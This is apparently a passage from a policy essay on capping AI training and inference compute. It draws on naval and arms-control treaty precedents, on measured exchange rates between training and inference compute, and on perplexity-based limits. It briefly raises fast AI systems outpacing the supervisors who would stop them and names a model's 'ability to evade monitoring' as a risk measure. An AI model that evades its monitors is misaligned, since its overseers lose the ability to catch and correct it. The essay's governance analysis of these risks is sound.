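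The first limit pools training compute with the compute used for a single answer. A model that took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train could use up to 10²⁶ on one answer, while a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ could use 5 × 10²⁶. An ordinary chatbot answer takes about 10¹⁵, so the limit would matter only for enormous models or extraordinarily long calculations. The training compute counts in full towards every answer, but earlier answers don't reduce the allowance for later ones, so a company could produce any number of them.

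A limit on the total doesn't restrict speed. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, an answer that needs 10²⁶ FLOP takes between 11 and 12 days. With ten times as many chips, it would take little more than a day. The people supervising such a system would have much less time to notice a problem and stop it. A separate speed limit addresses this danger, and a developer can't get around it by training a smaller model.

Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, and capability a proxy for risk. He accepts that better algorithms could make the two limits outdated. The case for them is that they are concrete and measurable, so they can serve as a backstop while governments develop liability rules and safety standards.

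By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted a treaty that would prohibit large training runs but let people keep using existing models (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

| Proposal | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
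| Aguirre | Training and inference behind one output | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | Speed of a running system | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Scher and colleagues | One training run | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | One post-training run | 10²³ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | Inference on existing models | No limit on the total, but monitored |

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the draft's limit.

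The lower limit on post-training exists because many powerful models are already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Governments can't recall downloaded copies, but they can try to prevent major improvements to them. The treaty text published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders, counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. If the ordinary limit of 10²⁴ FLOP applied to this training, a developer could add 25% to the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 in one run, compared with 2.5% under the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP.

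The draft treats inference more leniently for two reasons. First, existing AI services are useful, and in August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that running the models of the time was unlikely to contribute much to building superintelligence. Second, they thought it would be much easier to check whether someone was creating a new model than whether an existing model was doing dangerous work. Like Barrett's reason, the second separates an activity that inspectors can police from one they may not be able to.

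Both proposals resemble the ozone groups in that staying below one limit earns no extra room under another, so a developer who gives up a large training run can't do more post-training or run a system faster in return. But an ozone cap also limits the total for each group, while the institute's draft, like other per-run thresholds, doesn't limit the number of approved runs.

The range-of-harm argument is about how people divide a fixed total, so it gives these proposals little direct support. Their limits make more sense if the danger comes from a single very large run or a very fast system, where the assumption of linear harm fails. An agreement could combine the two approaches by setting both a yearly total for each kind of compute and a limit on each run.

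Leaving total inference uncapped is the riskiest part of the institute's design. By Wiener's reasoning about methane, it gives inference a weight of zero. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control inference as well as training if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could automate much of AI research. AI systems have taken on more of that research since the draft appeared, so the draft's own grounds for leaving inference uncapped are now weaker.

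## The case for limited exchange between baskets

An agreement could cap training and inference separately but let countries move a limited amount of allowance between the two caps. The economic case for this compromise is that the first few units moved save the most money.

Take the earlier example of a country that has to cut 40 units of compute. Equal cuts under separate caps cost $800 million, while a pool brought the cost down to $600 million by shifting ten units of cuts from inference to training. If the agreement let the country shift only five, it would cut 25 units of training and 15 of inference:

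Cost = 25²/2 + 3 × 15²/2 = $650 million

Half the exchange between baskets gives three-quarters of the saving from full exchange. The last few units to move save little, because by then the two baskets' marginal costs are almost equal.

Negotiators can limit exchange by capping the amount that moves between baskets, by setting lower ceilings within a higher one, or by making a party give up more than it gains. EPA's 1% deduction on CFC trades was a mild version of the last method. Naval and nuclear arms treaties contain larger examples of all three.

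### The 10% clause in the London Naval Treaty

The 1922 Washington treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It also restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but didn't limit the number of cruisers. By 1927, *Time* was reporting that this had produced a new type of "super-cruiser". According to Pen & Sword's summary of *Warships After London*, France and Japan in particular used cruisers and submarines to make up for having fewer battleships. Current AI rules leave a similar gap, since *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds trigger duties for training but not for inference.

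When the naval powers met in London in 1930 to limit the remaining types of warship, they had much the same disagreement as in the debate over compute. France favoured "global tonnage", a single total for each navy. Britain wanted a separate limit for each category of ship. As a compromise, France proposed separate categories with limited transfers among all of them.

Britain's counterproposal was narrower. *Naval Armaments*, a newspaper report from that February in Papers Past, describes a plan in which tonnage could move down from heavy cruisers to light cruisers and destroyers, and freely between those last two, but which excluded battleships and aircraft carriers. It also describes a ton of submarine and a ton of cruiser as obviously not interchangeable.

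Countries wanted some flexibility because they needed different fleets. Britain had bases all over the world and preferred many small cruisers, while the United States had few bases and preferred large ones. Time quotes the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, saying that transfers would help countries that needed a large proportion of small cruisers.

The final text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, allowed even less movement. Article 16 set the tonnage limits for 1936. Article 17 permitted transfers only between destroyers and light cruisers (cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less). A transfer could not exceed 10% of the receiving category's limit.

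| Country | Light cruiser limit (tons) | With the largest transfer in | Destroyer limit (tons) | With the largest transfer in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 143,500 | 157,850 | 150,000 | 165,000 |
| British Commonwealth | 192,200 | 211,420 | 150,000 | 165,000 |
| Japan | 100,450 | 110,495 | 105,500 | 116,050 |

Britain could therefore build 19,220 more tons of light cruisers if it gave up the same tonnage of destroyers, but it couldn't use any of its destroyer tonnage for heavy cruisers or submarines. In notes exchanged after the signing, the United States agreed separately with Japan and Britain that old cruisers could be replaced only by cruisers of the same kind. This prevented countries from using the replacement rules to get around the split between heavy and light cruisers.

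A percentage limit is of little use to a small navy. The February newspaper report gives the example of a country with three 10,000-ton cruisers. A tenth of their total tonnage is 3,000 tons, less than a third of one ship. Likewise, 10% of a small compute budget might be too little for a useful training run.

It is unclear how much tonnage governments moved under Article 17, but there is more evidence of how they built within the limits. Some limits exceeded existing fleets, and according to Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference*, the United States started a building programme to reach its cruiser allotment. A later treaty paused construction of light cruisers between 8,000 and 10,000 tons for six years, which suggests that navies had been building light cruisers nearly as big as heavy ones.

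In 1935 Britain also accepted a much larger shift between categories. The *Anglo-German Naval Agreement* let Germany match the submarine tonnage of the whole British Commonwealth, provided that Germany's total fleet tonnage did not exceed 35% of the Commonwealth's. Germany could therefore give up other ships to build submarines, although Britain had opposed transfers into that category five years earlier.

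The limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines bound only the United States, Japan and the British Commonwealth. Article 21 let any of them exceed its limits if an outside power's warship building threatened its security, and the other two could then expand in proportion. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes from the system's breakdown that arms limits are vulnerable when they leave out some countries or some technologies. That is a strong warning against leaving inference uncapped, but it is little help in judging whether the 10% clause was a good idea.

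### The price of a heavy cruiser

Article 18 of the same treaty set an exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers. The United States could build 18 heavy cruisers, but it could replace each of the last three with 15,166 tons of light cruisers. A heavy cruiser weighed about 10,000 tons, so the United States could build about 1.5 tons of light cruiser for each ton of heavy cruiser it gave up.

The negotiators probably chose the odd figure to make the two countries' totals equal. Britain's two cruiser limits add up to 339,000 tons. With 15 heavy cruisers (150,000 tons) and its ordinary light cruiser limit (143,500 tons), the United States would have been 45,500 tons short of that. A third of the shortfall is 15,167 tons. During the talks, the US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, had suggested letting each country copy the other's cruiser fleet exactly. The final treaty gave only the United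 States such an option, and only for moving from heavy cruisers to light ones.

The Americans don't seem to have planned to use it. President Hoover said at a press conference that the last of the 18 cruisers would be laid down in 1933, 1934 and 1935, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. His government evidently thought a heavy cruiser was worth more than the light cruisers it would have to give up.

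Article 18 shows that governments can agree on an exchange rate without a scientific measure of equivalence. This is encouraging for compute, which has no such measure. However, a rate chosen to equalise totals may not reflect danger.

Making a party give up more than it gains also reduces the savings from exchange. If the country in the example above had to give up two units of training for every unit of inference it gained, it would stop after gaining about three units. It would save only $29 million, although its total cut would rise from 40 units to about 43. A steep rate therefore suits an agreement in which exchange is meant to be a last resort.

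### Ceilings inside ceilings

The first US-Soviet agreement on offensive nuclear weapons, part of the SALT I accords of 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States had not added any strategic missiles since 1967, when it had 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. But it was fitting them with multiple warheads (MIRVs) that could each strike a different target. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* argues that the resulting growth in warheads seriously undercut the agreements.

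The next treaty, SALT II, added limits on these missiles. President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. Article III, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, sets one total for heavy bombers, ballistic missiles fired from aircraft, and launchers of land-based and submarine-based missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists the three lower ceilings that Article V sets within that total.

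| What counts towards the ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| All the launchers, bombers and air-launched missiles in Article III | 2,400, falling later to 2,250 |
| All multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| All multiple-warhead missiles | 1,200 |
| Land-based multiple-warhead missiles | 820 |

Each ceiling also counts the weapons covered by the lower ceilings. A country could start with 820 land-based and 380 other multiple-warhead missiles, 120 bombers with cruise missiles and 1,080 weapons of other kinds, for a total of 2,400. It could then replace 300 of the land-based missiles with submarine-based ones. But it could not have more than 820 land-based multiple-warhead missiles, however many other weapons it gave up.

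This arrangement suited two countries with very different forces. The Soviet Union had about 1,500 land-based missiles by the end of the SALT I talks, and the Americans worried that the largest could destroy American missiles in hardened launch sites. An equal total let each side keep a different mix, while the lower ceilings limited the weapons that most worried negotiators.

Neither country ratified the treaty. In January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that both sides honoured its terms until 1986. The ceilings counted launchers, so a country with room under the multiple-warhead ceilings could still add warheads by replacing single-warhead missiles with multiple-warhead ones. Article IV restrained this growth by also limiting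 warheads per missile, with a maximum of ten on the one new type of light land-based missile each side could introduce.

A compute agreement could copy this structure by setting an overall ceiling of 400 units and, within it, a ceiling of 100 for training. A country could use spare training allowance for inference, but it could never use more than 100 units for training. This design would make sense if negotiators were confident that training was the more dangerous use. But if developers could do much more with each FLOP than before, a ceiling in FLOP would not limit the gain, just as a ceiling on launchers did not limit the extra warheads.

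### A transfer rule for compute

The following numbers are an illustration, not anyone's proposal. Suppose a country has a yearly cap of 100 units for training and 300 for inference. It may raise its training cap by up to 10%, giving up two units of inference for each unit of training it gains.

It can gain at most 10% of 100, or ten units of training, by giving up 20 units of inference. Its training total can therefore rise to at most 110 units, leaving 280 for inference. Under a full pool with the same overall budget, it could use all 400 units for training.

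The last two columns show the total harm if a unit of inference does 1 unit of harm and a unit of training does 5 or 20, as in the earlier example.

| Rule | Largest training total | Inference left | Harm if training does 5 per unit | Harm if training does 20 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caps | 100 | 300 | 800 | 2,300 |
| Limited exchange | 110 | 280 | 830 | 2,480 |
| Full pool | 400 | 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

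Limited exchange raises the worst case by only 4% to 8% over separate caps, while a pool more than doubles it. The 10% limit provides most of this protection. Without it, the country could convert all 300 units of inference into 150 units of training and reach 250 units for training. With the limit and a one-for-one rate, it could still reach only 110 units for training, but it would keep 290 for inference instead of the 280 left at a two-for-one rate.

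Transfers from training to inference need their own rule. If the 10% limit also applied to them, the country could add up to 30 units to its inference cap. At the same exchange rate, it would give up 15 units of training. It would then have 85 units for training and 330 for inference, a total of 415, which is more than the two original caps combined. To keep the total from rising, the agreement would have to make the country give up at least one unit for each unit it gained, in either direction.

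Saving allowances for later years could also defeat the 10% limit. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies bank unused inference allowances. If a country could bank the training units it gained by transfer, it could convert ten a year for five years and use 150 units for training in the fifth. Transferred units should therefore expire at the end of the year. They also shouldn't count towards a country's future caps, or the agreement could repeat EPA's dispute over HCFC baselines.

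No published AI proposal appears to combine separate training and inference caps with limited transfers between them. Koopmanschap and Barten list policies from eight proposals, and none includes such a transfer. Bornstein and Bedi cap only inference. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues cites the Washington naval treaty, but as a precedent for naming the ships that countries had to scrap.

Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues, comes closer because it has two separate caps and a market. Countries would limit their production of robots and compute, and companies would buy and trade permits for each, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). A review titled *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the American caps for 2032 at 80 million robots and the equivalent of five billion H100s. Neither account mentions converting robot permits into compute permits,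 and the compute cap doesn't separate training from inference.

### Rates and classification

Limited exchange still needs a legal exchange rate, as a pool does, but a mistake in the rate matters less. In the example, ten units of training replace 20 units of inference. If a unit of training really does h times as much harm as a unit of inference, the largest transfer changes total harm by:

10 × h − 20 = 10 × (h − 2)

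A rate of two is right if h is 2. If h is 5, the transfer adds 30 units of harm, and if h is 20, it adds 180. Negotiators can therefore set the size of the transfer according to how much error they will tolerate.

The right rate may also depend on how much of each kind of compute is already in use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating a model's capabilities with a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and inference compute. If the weights are equal, the amount of inference needed to replace one unit of training is the ratio of inference to training. That ratio is 3 when a model uses 100 units of training and 300 of inference, about 2.5 at 110 and 280, and 1 at 200 of each. The formula describes a single model's capabilities, not the risk from a country's total compute, but it illustrates an advantage of small transfers, which keep the mix close to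 the one for which negotiators chose the rate.

Classification is a harder problem for limited exchange, which needs it as much as separate caps do. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement over whether compute thresholds should include only pre-training or also later improvements and the running of models. Training methods may also change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that updating a model could become a small part of training compute, and that much of the rest could be inference.

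The naval powers had an easier task. They classified ships by displacement and gun calibre, and had to report both within a month of starting construction. A cruiser also stays a cruiser for years, whereas the same chips can switch from inference to training within a day.

The exchange rate itself can encourage cheating. In the example, a country that wants ten more units of training can legally give up 20 units of inference. If it instead does the training secretly and reports it as inference, it uses up only ten units and avoids the 10% limit. A one-for-one rate would remove the ten-unit advantage, but it would also let countries give up less inference for each legal transfer into training. Under strictly separate caps, the same country would have no legal way to get the extra training, so it might be even more tempted to cheat.

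One way to reduce these problems is to allow transfers only from training to inference, much as Britain wanted tonnage to move only from heavy cruisers to smaller ships. An error in the exchange rate could then never push training above its cap. The rule would help a country whose hospitals and businesses were short of inference, but not one that needed more training. It would also allow transfers in the wrong direction if large amounts of inference turned out to be more dangerous than training.

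## Can inference compute replace training compute?

A transfer rule must specify how many units of inference compute can replace one unit of training compute. Much of the dispute over baskets depends on whether a stable number exists. If the two kinds of compute replace each other freely, a tight cap on training mostly pushes developers into inference, so only a cap covering both would limit what AI systems can do. If neither can replace the other, each cap has a separate effect. If they replace each other at a rate that changes with the task and the model, no fixed weight would make a pooled total a reliable measure of capability.

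Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* gives an example in which training and inference compute are interchangeable. A developer has used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and 10²⁶ to run it, and wants twice the output. It can use another 10²⁶ on inference to run twice as many copies, or use the extra 10²⁶ to train a more efficient model that produces the doubled output with the original amount of inference. Both routes bring the total to 3 × 10²⁶, so a pooled cap with equal weights would correctly count them as equal. But according to Epoch AI, the exchange works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, beyond which further substitution brings diminishing returns.

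### Board games and early language models

An early measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), in which Jones trained AlphaZero, a game-playing program, on the board game Hex. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before each move, so either more training or more searching can make it stronger. Jones found that the two trade off according to a simple relationship. This surprised Jones, who had expected play to need much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve only the move at hand, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

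Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) looked at five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Some use extra training compute to save inference compute. For example, a developer can train a smaller model on more data than would be most efficient for training alone. Each answer then takes less compute, because smaller models need less compute to run. Meta did this with Llama 3, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Other techniques use extra inference compute to save training compute, for instance by having a model produce many answers and keeping the best.

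Their rule of thumb was that a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their warning that techniques and fields vary too much for precise general figures. The range over which training and inference compute can be traded efficiently grows with model size for some techniques and shrinks for others.

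Snell and colleagues' *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) tested two ways of using extra inference on difficult prompts. In one, a second model scored the steps of possible solutions and guided a search among them. In the other, the model adapted its answers to the prompt as it went along. The better method depended on how hard the problem was. Choosing the method to suit each prompt made inference more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and picking the best. At equal total FLOP, a small model with extra inference could beat a model 14 times its size, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. Extra inference seems to make an existing ability more reliable but does much less where training hasn't produced the ability.

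In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which cites Jones as well as Villalobos and Atkinson, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. This agrees with the 2023 rule of thumb, but the range is already too wide for a legal weight.

### Measurements on reasoning models

Late in 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from roughly 20% to 80%. The curve for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so the same gain would have taken about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make such large increases at first because they had been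 using so little compute for reinforcement learning. Still, the charts suggest that training compute is not uniform either, since the value of a FLOP depends on the stage of training in which the developer uses it.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements, matching public test results with estimates of each model's training compute. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by training compute and averaged the ten best results at each level of token use. By this measure, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the test to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million.

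Those counts imply that it takes about 14 times as many inference tokens to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Ruiloba Portilla gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts don't support that figure. Both figures fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected. On a test of reasoning over long documents, making up for the same cut took closer to ten times as many tokens.

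A compute cap would count FLOP, but these rates are in tokens, and larger models use more FLOP per token. Under the usual recipe for getting the most from a training budget, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, so ten times the training compute gives a model about 3.2 times as large. Generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take about 4.5 times as many FLOP as the larger model would use. But many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, yet uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. For such a pair, 14 times the tokens would take about ten times the FLOP. The same measurement therefore supports two quite different weights, depending on how developers build their models.

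The gpt-oss models are also useful for comparing tasks, because OpenAI released both on the same day. The larger one scored higher at every level of token use. Ruiloba Portilla also compared how much each model improved when it reasoned for longer. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, where AI agents handle simulated customer-service requests, the smaller model gained more. Results varied across tests, but the larger model tended to gain more on harder ones. Inference is thus a poorer replacement for training on hard tasks, which probably matter most for safety. A weight based on customer-service tasks would overstate how much extra inference helps with scientific programming.

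Gains from inference also level off. When Ruiloba Portilla sorted models by the half-year of their release, scores flattened as tokens increased in every period, and in most periods the run with the most tokens didn't have the best score. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they keep improving for longer before they plateau. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens fell from one period to the next on AIME and went up and down on the other tests.

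These results make it seem less likely that a developer could use inference to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁷. A smaller jump is still plausible, and it would matter for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. On questions like those in GPQA, a model trained just under the limit could match one trained with ten times the limit by using 14 times as many tokens during inference.

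The evidence has large gaps. Most training figures for closed models are outside estimates, and the tests lean towards science and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Ruiloba Portilla looked only at single runs, and selecting the best of repeated attempts could raise the ceiling. There were also too few results to show whether the exchange rate is changing between generations, so negotiators who chose a weight today would not know how soon they would need to revise it.

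### What the rates mean for a pooled cap

All these measurements compare multiples, such as 14 times the tokens for a tenth of the training, but a treaty's weight has to be based on amounts of compute. Training happens once, while inference happens for every question, so the conversion between them depends on how many questions people ask.

Suppose a developer can train a model with either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and an ordinary question takes 10¹⁵ FLOP on either model. The larger training run uses an extra 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the GPQA rate, the smaller model can match the larger one's answers by generating 14 times as many tokens, which uses an extra 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per question. After about 7 billion questions, this extra inference compute equals the extra training compute. OpenAI was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, and at that rate a company would reach 7 billion in under three days.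 A mass-market service would therefore use less compute in total by training the larger model.

A laboratory with 7 million hard questions needs only 9 × 10²² FLOP of extra inference to avoid 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, so each FLOP of inference replaces a thousand of training. A service that answers 7 trillion questions needs a thousand FLOP of inference to replace each FLOP of training. A weight for converting inference into training compute that was right for one of these users would be wrong by a factor of a million for the other.

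The exchange rate also affects how capable a system can become under a given cap. Suppose a country with a pooled cap of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP trains a model with half of it and uses the other half to answer 100 billion questions at 10¹⁵ FLOP each. If it instead answered one billion questions at 10¹⁷ FLOP each, it would use the same total compute, but each answer would get 100 times as much inference. The table shows how large a training run the country would need to get equally good answers at 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer.

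| Exchange rate | Extra inference that matches ten times more training | Training run that would give equally good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Long-document test | 10 times | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| GPQA Diamond | 14 times | about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Top of Villalobos and Atkinson's range | 100 times | 10²⁷ FLOP |

The results from the two measured rates differ by a factor of about two. Including the cautious end of the 2023 rule of thumb raises that to a factor of ten. In every row, the answers match those of a model that the country could not have trained even with its whole budget. The figures are probably too high, because the recent rates come from comparing models whose training compute differed by a factor of about ten, and the gains could level off well before inference compute reached 100 times its original level. But even a tenth of the smallest gain would be hard to see in a pooled total that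 stayed the same.

Separate caps of 10²⁶ each would not have prevented this either, because the country only moved compute within its inference budget. Aguirre's limit on the training and inference behind a single output would also have failed to prevent it, because the extra inference raises the total for each answer by about one part in a billion. An agreement meant to prevent this kind of gain would have to limit the inference used on one task, and a developer could respond by dividing the task into pieces.

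### How inference feeds back into training

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of larger inference budgets depend on whether developers use the compute to give customers better answers or to train the next model internally. The second use makes inference compute harder to separate from training compute.

In the basic method, a developer lets a model reason at length to produce better answers than it could give quickly, then trains a model of similar size to give those answers directly. The new model becomes the starting point for another round. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned in much the same way. Its search found better moves than its neural network produced alone, and the network learned to imitate them. The method depends on being able to tell good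 answers from bad ones, which is easy in Go and often possible in mathematics and programming, but much harder in fields where nobody can quickly check the result.

Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of inference. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model to make successful attempts more likely. Generating a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes roughly 6. If a developer generates 64 attempts and trains on all of them, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute. If it trains on only the eight most useful, generation's share rises to 73%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that developers turned to this kind of training after GPT-4, when they made little progress in scaling up pre-training, and that it produced o1, o3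 and GPT-5.

Existing inference budgets are large enough to supply a lot of training data. Bornstein and Bedi's estimate implies 10²⁷ FLOP of inference a year. At about 10¹² FLOP per token, 1% of that would generate 10 trillion tokens, two-thirds as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Most ordinary chatbot output wouldn't be worth training on, but a developer generating text for training could choose problems with checkable answers.

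The draft by Scher and colleagues is weak here because it limits a single post-training run to 10²³ FLOP but leaves total inference uncapped. Within that limit, a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token could train on about 330 billion tokens, or some 40 million worked solutions of 8,000 tokens each. The draft therefore limits how many solutions a model can train on in one run, but not how much inference goes into improving each solution. Whether that inference should count as training is partly a legal question, and inspectors would have to be able to apply the answer.

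It is harder to find out how far developers have already taken this process. Ruiloba Portilla points to two trends that make it cheaper. Models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the most efficient size for their training budgets, which makes them cheaper to run. The price of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has also been falling by a median factor of about 73 a year, or 27 in a different calculation that drops one outlying series. We would expect both trends if developers were generating huge amounts of training data, but also if they just wanted to serve customers cheaply, so the evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is circumstantial.

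How much inference a country's chips can do also depends on more than operations per second. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that compares inference hardware by memory and communication between chips, as well as FLOP/s. A cap in FLOP/s would not count improvements in memory or communication, just as the American TPP score did not count the H200's faster memory.

### Limiting capability instead

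If no weighting factor can reliably convert FLOP into capability, an agreement might work better if it limited capability directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing shared safety standards on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a text of n tokens:

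Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A perfect predictor scores 0, and a model that always gives the right token a 50% probability scores 0.69. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose only from 40% to 47% between GPT-4 and that model. Evidently, a small change in the score can come with a large change in ability.

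Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit doesn't loosen as pre-training algorithms improve. But perplexity measures only pre-training. Neither reinforcement learning nor reasoning at length before answering lowers it. In an ozone-style agreement, a perplexity limit would therefore cover only the pre-training group, not reinforcement learning or inference.

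Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Perplexity misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Some of Kaplan's evidence compares OpenAI models on perplexity and on an index of overall capability.

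| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well but are 22 points apart in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than either model but is 12 points behind o3 in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's text-prediction scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that period must have come from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

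*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would allow. Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress would have continued under a fixed limit, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. The estimate could also be too low, since developers facing a real limit would move people and compute from pre-training to whatever the limit didn't cover.

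Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because their software splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the values of −ln p add up to 900 for each. A model whose software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90, while one whose software splits it into 1,250 scores 0.72 and looks far closer to the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Testers can adjust for the number of tokens, as Ivanov did.

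Deliberate gaming would be harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might disagree about less obvious ones, such as training a model for a goal other than predicting the next token.

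Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn one of today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that developers would keep finding better algorithms under a limit, so progress could jump if someone broke the limit or governments relaxed it. They still support the proposal because it would slow development and could be the start of a broader standard. The two sides are closer than they look, since Pachocki had listed the proposal's neglect of advances outside pre-training as one of its difficulties.

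Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the dangers more closely than FLOP or perplexity. But like perplexity, they describe individual models, so caps based on them wouldn't limit how many copies a company runs or for how long. A government worried about the total amount of AI work would still need to limit inference too.

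## Can inspectors tell training from inference?

Separate caps on training and inference work only if governments agree which operations belong under which cap and outsiders can check. Several existing rules for counting training compute agree about ordinary pre-training but differ on newer methods, in which AI models generate much of the training material.

### Rules for counting training compute

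Aguirre's rule, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, is the broadest. It starts from an output, such as a chatbot's answer, and counts every computation that could have changed that output by producing a different result. Aguirre calls this set the "compute causal graph". It covers running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another model wrote some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the material. Doubtful cases count unless there is a clear reason to think a computation had no effect.

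A fine-tuned model's total therefore includes the original model's training, the fine-tuning, and any computation that prepared its data. A distilled model learns from a larger model's outputs, so its total also includes the larger model's training. Aguirre excludes discarded trials. If a developer trains several models and a person picks one, training the others doesn't count towards the chosen model's total.

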